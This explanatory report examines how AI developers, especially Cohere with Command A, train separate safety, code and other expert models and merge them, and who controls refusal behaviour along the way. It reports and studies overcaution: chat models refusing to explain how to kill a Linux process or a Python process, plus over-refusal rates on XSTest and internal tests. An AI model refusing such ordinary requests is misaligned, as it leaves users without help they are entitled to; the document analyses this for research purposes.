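# Who makes safety decisions when AI models are trained as separate experts and then merged

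## What is an expert-then-merge pipeline, and which safety decisions does it contain?

Companies build large language models in two phases. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training, which covers everything after that, teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Since 2025, a growing number of developers have split post-training into parallel projects. They make several copies of one model, train each copy for a different domain, such as code or mathematics, and combine the copies into the single model they release. This process is called an expert-then-merge pipeline, and each copy is an expert. Some developers also train a safety expert, a copy that learns to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. How the released model responds to a dangerous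 request then depends on how well the developer trained the safety expert and on how merging affected what that expert learned.

### What post-training changes

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models complete the same sentence about who was US president in 2006. A large Llama model that has only been pre-trained names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

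Developers have two main methods for producing that change. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For code and mathematics, the scorer can be a program that runs tests or checks for a known result. Harmlessness has no such check, so its score depends on somebody's judgement of what a good answer looks like. Developers score it with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, or with a language model that grades against a written rubric. Xiaomi used rubrics for helpfulness and safety, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

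That judgement can be too cautious. In 2023, people often tested chat models by asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert reproduces a reply that declines to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being", and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request about Python. Lambert thinks it is wrong to blame the training technique for over-refusal, which is refusing a request that deserved an answer. He says the modelling team's guidelines for selecting data, together with the training methods, set the balance between caution and other abilities, and the instructions that accompany a deployed model add to the effect. If he is right, over-refusal is largely a staff decision.

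A developer cannot change how readily a model refuses requests without risking its other abilities, because they all share the same parameters. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that trained a model to follow compass directions through city streets, then tested it on directions using left and right. SFT cut the model's step-by-step accuracy on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. Engineers call the wider pattern the see-saw effect, which the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes as improvement in one domain degrading another. The navigation experiment did not measure refusals, but the same mechanism could affect them.

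### One model, one mixture

The older way to manage the see-saw was to train a single model on everything. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 with roughly 10,000 example answers for SFT, a reward model built from human comparisons, and RL against that reward model. Later recipes added stages and data but mostly kept all the domains in the same stages. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the last stage as an "all-scenario" RL run that used rewards for helpfulness and safety alongside rewards for correct reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the safety rewards came from a dedicated model trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe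 or unsafe.

A little arithmetic shows why such a run sets domains against one another. Training on a mixture minimises a weighted sum of errors,

L = m₁L₁ + m₂L₂ + … + mₙLₙ,

where each m is one domain's share of the training data and the shares add up to one. With a fixed budget, raising safety data from, say, 5% to 10% of the mixture takes five points away from code, mathematics or something else. Rewards pull against each other in a similar way when one update has to serve them all. Common settings are a further source of friction. In its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek (2025) found that mathematics could do better with only a weak penalty on drifting from the starting model, or with no penalty at all. Engineers who run one job for every domain must either compromise on such a setting or vary it domain by domain. So much follows from the design. How teams inside a lab settle the shares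 is largely unknown outside it.

Training on a single mixture has the advantage of keeping every domain in view throughout. For V3.2, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one RL stage, and said this balanced the domains and avoided the forgetting that comes with training them in sequence. But V3.2 was already halfway between a single mixture and separate experts. DeepSeek had first trained specialists in six areas, including mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search but not safety, and used their answers as training data for the final model.

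### Experts in parallel

A full expert-then-merge pipeline begins with a common starting model, usually the product of a general round of SFT. Separate teams or separate runs then train copies of it, each with whatever data, scoring and settings suit its domain. Next an integrator, the person or group that combines the experts and chooses among the results, turns the copies back into one model. There are two main ways to do this. In weight merging the integrator averages the parameters,

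θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ,

where the merge weights w set each expert's share. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation a student model writes its own answers, and a training program nudges the student's probability for each next token towards the probability that an expert would have assigned. A routing rule decides which expert supervises which prompt. Further training usually follows, to mend what the combination damaged or to improve the model's style.

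Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new arrangements directly in *MOPD*. They started every method from the same 30-billion-parameter model and measured its gains in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Scores are averaged over the three domains, with 0 meaning no gain over the starting model and 1 meaning the full gain of a dedicated expert.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Score |
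|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | Trains on all domains in one run | 0.88 |
| Sequential RL | Trains on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| SFT on experts' answers | Has one model imitate text that the experts wrote | 0.82 |
| Plain weight merging | Averages the experts equally | 0.33 |
| Task arithmetic | Adds the experts' changes to the starting model, with chosen coefficients | 0.86 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | Has experts supervise the student's own answers | 0.94 |

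The old mixed run had the second-best results, so quality is only part of the case for experts, and perhaps not the larger part. Ma and colleagues also stress that the expert runs are independent, so each can have its own settings and a failure in one does not affect the others. In sequential training, a later stage can reduce the gains from an earlier one. Instruction following, trained first, kept 98% of its possible gain, but mathematics, trained second, ended with 57% and lost accuracy during the software stage that followed.

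This result calls for some caution because the team was testing its own method and none of the three domains was safety. The ranking of methods can also change. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked with six experts, none of them for safety, that had moved far from their common starting point. Ordinary distillation recovered only 30.0% of the experts' average gain, compared with 42.3% for the best weight-merging method. A more elaborate recipe, ending in a short repair stage, recovered 97.0%. The repair stage raised general reasoning from 76.8 to 78.9 points but lowered business understanding from 81.7 to 80.9 and domain reasoning from 69.7 to 68.8.

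When experts are trained separately, developers still have to settle how much each domain should count. Part of that debate moves to the combination step, and the rest sometimes returns elsewhere in the pipeline. For example, one remedy for experts that have drifted too far is to warm up the student on mixed SFT data before distillation. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) objects that someone must then design a data mixture and balance the domains again, which undoes some of the benefit of developing the experts independently.

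The word "expert" has another meaning in AI, and both meanings often appear in the same document. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks in its layers, and a learned switch picks a few of them for each token to save computation. Those sub-networks cannot work alone, and no team trains one of them to be the safety part. A post-training expert is a complete model that could answer users by itself. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds, because the company merged two post-training experts to make a model that has 256 internal experts. "Routing" also has two meanings. In a mixture-of-experts model, it selects sub-networks for every token the model processes. In distillation, it matches prompts to teachers and happens only during training.

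### Where the method came from

The techniques behind these pipelines date from 2022. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the parameters of several models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. Li and colleagues trained language models in parallel on different kinds of text and then combined them, a method they called Branch-Train-Merge. At the end of the year, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic. They subtracted the starting model's parameters from a fine-tuned model's and called the difference a "task vector", which they could add to a model to give it an ability or subtract to remove one.

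It is not obvious that averaging two networks should produce anything useful. With unrelated networks it generally does not, because their internal units sit in unrelated orders and the average mixes parts that do different jobs. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, identify a shared starting model as the most important condition for success. Fine-tuning tends to move the parameters only slightly, so the copies stay in one region where the error is low and the points between them are usually good too. They give a bound. For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the error of the averaged model exceeds the mean of the two errors by at most

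(S/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where S limits how sharply the error can curve. The allowance grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the gap between two experts quadruples it. The formula assumes a single measure of error, whereas a code expert and a safety expert train on different ones, which makes it a guide and no more. Still, it suggests that a code team that trains its expert much longer can make merging harder for the safety team without ever touching safety data.

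### Who uses it

The published record of large-scale use begins with Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which calls the model the first large-scale attempt to merge parallel expert tracks. DeepSeek's half-way version followed in December 2025. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, published in January 2026, was by Lambert's account the first to document the modern distillation version, and it lists safety alignment among the areas with separate teachers. DeepSeek (2026) then replaced its mixed RL stage entirely, distilling V4 from more than ten teachers. By June, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also cited NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Kuaishou's KAT-Coder-V2. KAT-Coder-V2.5, with five experts, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, with twelve, appeared in July. *Motif 3* (2026) followed in August with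 seven experts, and Reflection's Beam came out in November. In the late November 2026 edition, Lambert adds NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the Chinese model GLM-5, but cautions that labs are "far from unanimous" about distillation and that recipes still vary widely.

Nearly all of these developers release their models' parameters for others to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about how they post-train their leading models. Lambert describes ChatGPT and Claude as products of many iterative rounds and notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details. OpenAI has disclosed a method it calls deliberative alignment. For its open model GPT-OSS-20B, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, this method used SFT to teach the model to recall and reason over written safety specifications, followed by RL with a safety-aware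 judge. This describes the content of the safety training, but not whether such training takes place in a separate expert. Outsiders cannot tell from published information whether any of the three companies merges experts to make its flagship models.

### Six decisions to follow

A developer with a single training mixture already has to write a refusal policy, gather safety data and approve a release. Training separate experts means the developer must also decide which experts to train and how to combine them, then use later training to repair the merge as well. Any of these six steps can change what the finished model refuses.

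1. The written policy on what to refuse. Someone has to say which requests are harmful, which only look harmful, and what a good refusal contains. Rubrics, labels and example answers all derive from this text, or from an unwritten version of it.

2. The safety training data. A policy has no effect on a model until it becomes prompts, labels and scores. The mix matters as much as the amount: a set made up of dangerous requests alone gives a model little reason to answer the question about the Linux process.

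3. The choice of experts. Upstage trained separate experts for safety and for abstention. Kuaishou's five for KAT-Coder-V2.5 covered software engineering, agentic reasoning, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. Where no expert is responsible for safety, refusal behaviour has to come from the common starting model or from some other stage of training.

4. The combination rule. In weight merging this means the merge weights. In distillation it means the routing, the weight on each teacher, and the treatment of prompts that belong to two domains at once, such as a coding request with a harmful purpose.

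5. The repair after the merge. Somebody decides which losses deserve fixing and which scores may slip in exchange. Liang and colleagues flagged an ability for repair when the merged model had recovered less than half of its expert's gain. A rule of that kind can only catch a loss of safety if safety is among the abilities that the team measures.

6. The release. At the release gate, a formal decision on whether a finished model may be deployed, the developer can accept the candidate, send it back for more training or withhold it. By then the five earlier decisions have fixed which candidates exist to choose from.

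## Who decided what in Cohere's Command A?

Command A is a 111-billion-parameter model that Cohere, a company based in Toronto, released in March 2025 for business customers. Cohere's report on the model covers the refusal policy, the training of the safety expert and what happened to the model afterwards. It is the fullest public account of safety in an expert-then-merge pipeline, but it gives much less detail about the people involved. It lists more than 200 contributors alphabetically, without roles, and attributes most decisions only to "we". An outsider trying to link a decision to a group has to rely on a few remarks about teams, two job adverts and a social media post by an employee.

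Cohere alternated between training one model and training six. It began with an instruct model, a generalist that follows instructions, and made six copies. It then trained each copy with SFT in one domain: code, safety, mathematics, multilingual work, retrieval (answering from documents supplied with the question) or general tasks with long inputs. Cohere averaged the six into one model and trained six more experts from it, in the same domains, in a stage it labels RL. Finally, it averaged those experts into a single model and polished it.

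### The policy and the starting model

Cohere made some safety decisions before any of these stages. It removed websites known for sexual content or child sexual exploitation from its pre-training text, and used a classifier to filter out low-quality pages, including more sexual content. It also had to decide what the finished model should refuse. Its "Core Safety behaviour" covers five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. The model may give facts, statistics and educational material on these subjects, but it must not support, encourage or enable harm. The list has no separate category for cyberattacks or for chemical or biological weapons.

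Those rules apply in what Cohere calls the default setting, where someone outside the company runs the model and Cohere has no control over the preamble, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In the enterprise setting, Cohere deploys the model for a customer, and the preamble selects one of two safety modes. Contextual mode resembles the default rules but allows sexual content. Strict mode bars the model from every topic in the five areas and also prohibits profanity. Cohere reasons that a journalist's editing tool and a customer-service chatbot need different limits.

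Customers and people who download the model therefore make one of the safety decisions, within limits that Cohere has trained into the model. According to the model card, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, the released version runs in contextual mode unless the user changes it. In Cohere's safety tests, however, "default setting" means the model with no preamble.

Cohere does not name the people who wrote the policy. It says that the model's capabilities and likely uses both drove its approach to safety, so product concerns had some influence. A Cohere job advert from a year later, *Member of Technical Staff, Safety for Agents* (2026), describes a small team within the modelling department that has "a lot of autonomy and decision-making power". The team works on data, training methods and evaluations, and collaborates with product and policy teams. If Cohere had a similar structure in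 2025, safety engineers probably wrote the policy with others and turned it into training themselves.

Cohere developed the instruct model centrally. Annotators rated pairs of answers and rewrote the better one if it fell short of the top mark. Cohere then compared four methods of learning from ratings like these and kept the one that did best across its tasks. All the experts, including the one for safety, started from this instruct model. Cohere says it chose a common start to give every expert the same special tokens for using tools and to protect the ability to handle long inputs. Neither reason concerns refusals, and Cohere mentions no refusal target for this stage.

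### How Cohere trained the safety expert

To limit over-refusal, Cohere balanced the dangerous requests in its training data with questions about safety topics that the model should answer and harmless requests that share the vocabulary and structure of dangerous ones. It also kept safety-increasing data, which contains requests the model should refuse, separate from helpfulness-inducing data, which contains requests it should answer. This let Cohere change the balance between them during training.

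People supplied some of the labels, and automated systems supplied the rest. The human annotators, some in-house and some from specialist vendors, were trained in Cohere's own safety concepts. To add variety, Cohere had its language model reword existing material and write answers in the voices of people with different identities and beliefs. Under the policy, Command A should not apologise when it refuses to produce unsafe content, because apologies leave a telltale pattern in the training data.

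The safety expert's first round was SFT. In the second, Cohere added preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Cohere found this crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer, so it used both together. In simplified form, the second round minimised

L = L_preference(helpfulness pairs) + L_SFT(safety examples),

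with equal weights on the two terms. The first term pushes the model towards the more helpful of two answers, and the second has it imitate safe responses. Cohere presents the equal weighting as peculiar to safety, although its code and multilingual experts also mixed some imitation into this stage.

Terms with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because a term's influence also depends on how large its errors are and how much data it is computed on. Cohere publishes neither figure. Whoever assembled the two datasets could therefore have shifted the balance without changing the weights.

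Cohere tried three formulas for the preference term. IPO and DPO performed about equally well, while SLiC gave a worse trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little. Cohere chose IPO. Although this was officially the RL stage, the safety expert was not trained with RL in the ordinary sense, because it learned from a fixed set of answers rather than from scores on new ones.

The safety team appears to have chosen its own training settings. Cohere says that merging lets each team tune these settings separately, and the published learning rates, which control how far each update moves the parameters, support this. During supervised fine-tuning, the safety expert's rate peaked at 10⁻⁴, twice the code expert's and four times the rate for mathematics, multilingual work and long inputs. In the second round it peaked at 10⁻⁶, half the rate for code and mathematics and less than a tenth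 of the multilingual rate.

### Two merges and the claim about parallel teams

Tom Hosking appears to be the only person at Cohere whose role in the merging is public. Hosking (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he "led the model merging work" for Command A and the smaller Command R7B. Cohere set the merge weights by manual search and says that 500 evaluation metrics informed the final model. Nothing public shows whether the safety team could reject a merged candidate that had lost some of the safety expert's behaviour.

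Two other sources suggest a central group working beside the specialists. Cohere's undated job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Post-Training* includes among the duties coordinating with "other specialist teams (Agentic, Code…)" to produce a model that is strong all round. *Florian STRUB*, a page on The Org, a third-party site of company organisation charts, lists one of Command A's contributors as co-head of "Command3 Post-training", which may or may not refer to Command A.

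Cohere says that merging lets multiple teams improve different abilities asynchronously, and that tracking 500 metrics would have been much less practical in a more centralised structure. The differences in learning rates and loss functions support the first claim. Cohere asserts the second without comparing the project with a centrally organised one or giving figures for time saved. It also does not describe how teams settled disagreements.

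Cohere's technical details also show that the teams depended heavily on one another. All six second-round experts started from the first merged model, so no team could start its final second-round run until that merge was done. Each team had to include a little data from other domains to keep its expert compatible with the rest. Even small inconsistencies in the style or formatting of shared data could make one expert damage another's abilities. The strongest mathematics candidates sometimes made the merged model worse, so Cohere tested them in smaller trial merges before choosing among them. The multilingual project collected answers from all the expert models and trained on the best answers. Its data also included safety examples.

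Cohere concludes that consistency between experts matters more than the quality of any one expert, and says that a significant part of the merging effort went into changing how the experts were trained. So the teams worked in parallel between merges but had to meet common requirements at each one. If a bad merge leads the specialist teams to change how they train their experts, then whoever does the merging has some say in how the safety expert is trained, as well as in its weight in the merge. Cohere gives no example of this happening with the safety expert.

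### Polishing

After the second merge, Cohere went back to training a single model, both to repair damage from merging and to bring the model's answers closer to what people prefer. First, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and Cohere used SFT to train the model to imitate the top-ranked one. Cohere then did preference tuning on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, followed by RL with the same reward model. It alternated between these last two steps until human preference stopped improving.

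In its section on safety training, Cohere says that polishing, which came after the experts were averaged together, had the biggest impact on the model's ability to respond "safely and helpfully". If that is right, the safety team's expert provided a starting point, but much of the control over safety lay with whoever chose the polishing data, trained the reward model and decided when to stop.

The statement is hard to check, though, because Cohere gives no safety scores from before and after polishing. The statement also combines two qualities, so it would fit a model that had only become more helpful on borderline requests. Safety staff may also have worked on the polishing themselves, but the contributor list doesn't give roles, so readers can't confirm this.

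It is also unclear why polishing helped so much. Cohere describes adding special preference data for instruction following, mathematics and code, but mentions none for safety. The prompts for the RL step included reasoning, multilingual, coding and preference tasks. Safety examples could have entered through the "highest quality datasets" in the first step. The reward model could also have influenced safety. Cohere trained it on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on roughly 350,000 better ones, with labels that came partly from human preferences. If so, annotators who were simply picking the better answer helped decide what the model would refuse, alongside the written policy.

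In the human tests that Cohere reports for this stage, annotators said whether they preferred the model or OpenAI's GPT-4o, both before and after the model was polished. The model's win rate, with ties counting as half, rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. The test set had about 800 prompts in those three categories and no safety category. Cohere sent its most promising candidates to the same kind of human test, so the results probably influenced which one it released. Cohere doesn't describe any minimum safety score that a candidate had to keep during polishing.

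### How safe was the result?

Cohere tested the finished model in English without a preamble and compared it with contemporary models. An internal team of specialist annotators provided a human baseline, with three people judging each item. Cohere used language models for most of the remaining judging because they were faster and cheaper. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Absolute safety | Wins against Command A on relative safety | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, internal test |
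|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 70.4 | n/a | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4 | 32.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.7 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Command R+ Refresh (Cohere's earlier model) | 30.2 | 16.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Absolute safety is the rate of safe responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful content. For relative safety, a panel of language models compares two models' responses to the same prompt and picks the safer one. If both are equally safe, the panel picks the better-written or more useful response. Because of this tie-break, Command A could finish behind Claude on absolute safety and far ahead of it on relative safety. Claude tended to give a non-specific refusal, while Command A engaged with the subject, which the panel preferred when both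 responses were safe. The panel matched human judgements 77.7% of the time.

The choice of measure is therefore also a safety decision. A team that optimises for relative safety will favour a model that engages with sensitive subjects, which is what Cohere wanted for its customers. This left the model weaker on absolute safety in some categories. Its responses were safe 89.7% of the time on violence and hate and 87.5% on child sexual exploitation, but only 63.1% on sexual content and 61.2% on self-harm. Claude scored 94.4% and 90.4% on the last two. Cohere does not explain the low score on sexual content, but it may be because the same parameters also had to serve contextual mode, which allows such content.

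Cohere defines absolute safety as the equally weighted average of scores in five areas, but Command A's published scores in those areas average 73.9%, not the headline 70.4%. The other large models' absolute safety scores are also lower than their averages, while the smaller models' scores match. Using the averages, Claude would score 90.7% and Command A would still be third among the large models, but the gap between them would grow from about 10 points to 17.

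Command A's over-refusal rate also depends on the test. XSTest is a public benchmark of harmless prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, and Command A refused 1.1% of them. Cohere considers this test saturated, meaning that most models now do too well for it to separate them. Cohere's internal set came from deliberate attempts to make Command R+ Refresh refuse harmless requests, and Cohere warns that it is especially hard for its own models. Command A refused 7.1% of that set, compared with 5.3% for Command R+ Refresh, although it was much safer than that model. Qwen 2.5 72B did a little better than Command A on absolute safety and refused fewer harmless requests on both tests.

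For the two enterprise modes, Cohere reports accuracy as the mean of how often the model answers what it should answer and how often it refuses what it should refuse. Command A reached 75.4% in contextual mode and 87.5% in strict mode, with over-refusal of 8.3% and 10.2%. These figures imply that it refused about 59% of the requests it should have refused in contextual mode and about 85% in strict mode. Cohere considered Mistral, Qwen and Llama models the relevant competitors for contextual mode, and GPT-4o and Claude for strict mode, because they target different markets. That choice helped Command A, because Claude reached 82.5% accuracy with contextual instructions, with over-refusal of 10.1%.

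Cohere also counts demographic fairness as part of enterprise safety. To test it, Cohere had models summarise how well a CV fitted a job, then changed the candidate's race or gender and checked whether the summaries differed meaningfully. Command A passed all the gender tests and failed about 1% of the race tests.

### Did Command A+ keep the method?

Cohere (2026) announced a successor, Command A+, on 20 May 2026. Cohere's technical post, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), says the model unifies the abilities of the earlier Command models, which included separate versions for reasoning, vision and translation. That could equally mean merging experts or training one model on all the data. Cohere's documentation mentions only SFT and RL across a wide range of domains.

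Cohere Labs' model card, *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, describes a model with 128 "experts" in the mixture-of-experts sense. Cohere also used distillation during compression, when it trained a version with mostly 4-bit parameters to match the full-precision model's output. Neither detail indicates whether separate teams trained post-training experts.

The launch documents for Command A+ do not mention merging, which is weak evidence that Cohere abandoned it. Command A's model card also omits that model's twelve experts and two merges, describing its post-training only as SFT and preference training. Those details appeared only in the long technical report, and the Command A+ launch documents contain nothing comparable. They still list safety modes as a feature, but give no safety scores and do not mention a safety expert.

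## How do merge weights trade safety against other abilities?

In weight merging, the integrator averages the experts' parameters, θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, using merge weights that must add up to one. No expert can gain weight unless another loses some. To see what a loss means, it helps to rewrite the formula. All the experts began as copies of one starting model, θ₀, so each expert is θ₀ plus the changes that its own training made. Call those changes τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Because the weights sum to one, the n weighted copies of θ₀ add up to exactly one θ₀, which leaves

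θ = θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + wₙτₙ.

A merge weight is the fraction of an expert's parameter changes that the integrator adds to the starting model. With six equally weighted experts, the merged model receives one sixth of each expert's changes, including those from the safety team's training.

Suppose the integrator wants better code and raises the code expert's weight from 1/6 to 1/3. The other five experts now share 2/3 instead of 5/6. If the integrator shrinks them in proportion, each drops from 1/6 to 2/15, so the safety expert loses 20% of its weight even though nobody set out to change safety. The integrator could instead hold safety at 1/6 and cut the remaining four experts to 1/8 each, or take the whole increase from safety and leave it with no weight.

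### Why refusals need not fall by 20%

Cutting an expert's merge weight reduces its contribution to the merged parameters, but behaviour doesn't change in proportion. Within the low-error region that Song and Zheng describe, an integrator can adjust the merge weights somewhat before performance suffers, but near the region's edge a small adjustment can have a large effect.

Experiments on merging two models have found both patterns. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended models that answer directly with models that reason at length. Accuracy and answer length changed slowly at low merge weights, then shifted sharply past a threshold. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-tuned models with their own pre-trained versions, at weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on a test of toxic text got worse as the pre-trained model gained weight, then levelled off near that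 model's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for one of the two models. The hazardous-knowledge test measures what a model knows, not whether it will share it, so the stable scores don't show whether merging affected refusals.

Changing the merge weights can also sharply reduce one ability while improving another. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) doubled every merge weight in a merged Llama model, so that the weights summed to two. Its coding score fell from 57.2 to 0.4, while its mathematics score rose from 74.5 to 77.1. An integrator who keeps the sum at one avoids this particular drop, but the result shows that one ability can be a poor guide to another.

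The size of an expert's changes matters as well as their weight, because the product wᵢτᵢ enters the merged model. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model on different safety tasks, one to refuse adversarial requests and the other to classify how harmful a request is. They merged the pair in four ways. The merged models still refused 81–85% of the adversarial requests, but classified harm with at most 12.9% accuracy. The two sets of changes were nearly at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. Refusal training dominated because it had moved the parameters further.

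By that logic, equal merge weights would not have given Command A's six experts equal influence. The safety expert had the highest published learning rate in the first round and one of the lowest in the second, so its changes may have been relatively large in the first merge and small in the second. This is a guess, because the size of the changes also depends on the number of training steps, which Cohere doesn't publish.

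Another reason is that the starting model for Command A's second merge, θ₀, was the product of the first merge, so it already contained some safety training. Lowering the safety expert's weight in the second merge removes part of what the second round added but does not affect the first round's contribution.

Cohere found that at 111 billion parameters, large changes to the merge weights moved performance in a domain by only 2–3%, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything. If safety behaved like the other domains, the 20% cut in the example would be hard to notice. But Cohere doesn't report the figure for safety separately, and an average over a domain can hide a larger drop in one category, such as self-harm.

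### How Cohere searched for its weights

Cohere chose its merge weights by hand. When a merged model did badly in a domain, the integrators raised the weight of that domain's expert. They also made small changes to each expert's weight in the best merged model so far to see whether the result improved. Cohere tried more complex merging methods, including one that follows a curve between models instead of a straight line, but found no significant improvement.

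Raising an expert's weight usually helped its own domain, but the damage to the domains that lost weight was much harder to predict, according to Cohere. Jeong and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a formula instead of human judgement. They merged eight experts (two each for instruction following, mathematics and coding, and one each for translation and safety) and fitted a curve to the scores of 36 test merges. The curve ranked unseen mixtures well by average score, with correlations of 0.94 on Gemma and 0.96 on Llama, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For mathematics on Gemma the correlation was −0.24, so the curve tended to rank mixtures in the wrong order. An integrator can therefore predict a new mixture's average score quite accurately without knowing which domain will get worse.

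Cohere ran leave-one-out merges to find out which experts were harming performance in other domains. The integrator drops one expert, merges the rest and checks whether any other domain improves. If mathematics improves without the safety expert, the two may be in what Cohere calls a collision. But when the weights must sum to one, dropping one of six equally weighted experts raises each of the others from 1/6 to 1/5, so mathematics might improve merely because its own expert has 20% more weight. Cohere doesn't explain how it told the two causes apart.

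An integrator who finds that one expert conflicts with the others can reduce that expert's weight or ask its team to train it differently. Cohere mainly describes changes to training, such as giving every expert data from other domains. *SMAT* (2026) proposes a later alternative that needs no shared data. The method periodically scales, masks and perturbs an expert's parameters during training to imitate the effects of merging. It improved merged models and added less than 2% to training time.

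Cross-domain data also makes merge weights harder to interpret. If the code and mathematics experts were each trained on some safety examples, the weight on the safety expert no longer measures how much safety training reaches the merged model, because some of it comes through experts that other teams control. Cohere doesn't publish how much safety data each expert received.

Averaging parameters is quick, but Cohere's bottleneck was evaluation, because every candidate had to generate answers to a large number of tests. If an integrator tries raising and lowering the weight of each of six experts, and also tries leaving each one out, it has 18 candidates. Scoring them all on Cohere's 500 metrics would produce 9,000 results for one round of the search. Cohere doesn't describe its shortcuts, but any developer in this position has a reason to run fewer or smaller tests. *OptiMer* (2026), which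 automated a search over 100 merges of a 27-billion-parameter model, scored each merge on only the first 100 questions of each test.

Judging safety from small tests is risky. A model that would refuse 85% of harmful requests in the long run can easily score between 78% and 92% on a sample of 100, so a real loss or gain of five points could be mistaken for noise.

Cohere has not published the final weights for either merge. It released the finished model's parameters, but outsiders cannot calculate the merge weights from these without the experts' parameters, and polishing changed the merged parameters afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether safety made up one sixth of the average or a larger or smaller share.

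### Averages and minimum scores

The weights follow from whatever rule the integrator uses to call one candidate better than another. Cohere doesn't say how many of its 500 metrics measured safety or how it combined them. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Assume that all 500 metrics count equally, that 40 of them test code and 10 test safety, and that a new candidate gains 3 points on every code metric and loses 5 on every safety metric. Nothing else changes. The average moves by

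(40 × 3 − 10 × 5) / 500 = 0.14,

so an integrator who goes by the average accepts the candidate. An integrator who requires a minimum safety score rejects it, provided that the loss takes safety below the minimum.

| Rule | Effect of the new candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 500 metrics | Rises by 0.14 | Accept |
| Average of six domain averages | Falls by 0.33 | Reject |
| Average after adding 30 safety metrics that also fall by 5 | Falls by 0.15 | Reject |
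| Minimum of 85 on safety, where the old score was 88 | Safety falls to 83 | Reject |

Under the first rule, the code gain would offset a loss of up to 12 points on every safety metric before the average fell. This can happen without anyone deciding that code matters more than safety, because people have written four times as many tests for code. Code is also easy to test automatically, so developers who don't correct for this are likely to start with more code tests than safety tests.

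Jeong and colleagues' experiments include a real example of this. They aimed for the highest plain average of five domain scores, with safety measured as the share of harmful requests the model refused. Of their 36 test merges on Gemma, the best combined two instruction-following experts and averaged 65.34. The runner-up combined one of those experts with the safety expert and averaged 65.19. When they repeatedly resampled the test questions, the winner changed in 40.9% of the samples. Whether the winning merge included the safety expert therefore depended on which questions happened to be in the tests.

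The winning pair refused 69.7% of harmful requests and scored 72.3 on instruction following. A three-expert mixture chosen using the fitted curve, with 26% of its weight on safety, refused 84.1% but scored 61.0 on instruction following. Their overall averages differed by only about a point.

The researchers then varied how much the safety score counted in the average and let the fitted curve choose the merge weights again.

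| Safety's share of the average score | Safety expert's merge weight, Gemma | Safety expert's merge weight, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal to the other domains) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 16% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 11% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.03 | 0 |

The curve predicts that on Llama, cutting safety's share of the priorities from a fifth to about a ninth would remove the safety expert from the merge altogether. On Gemma, the same cut would leave the safety expert with more than half its weight. Nobody built and tested these models. A manager who approved this modest change in priorities would have had little idea which result to expect.

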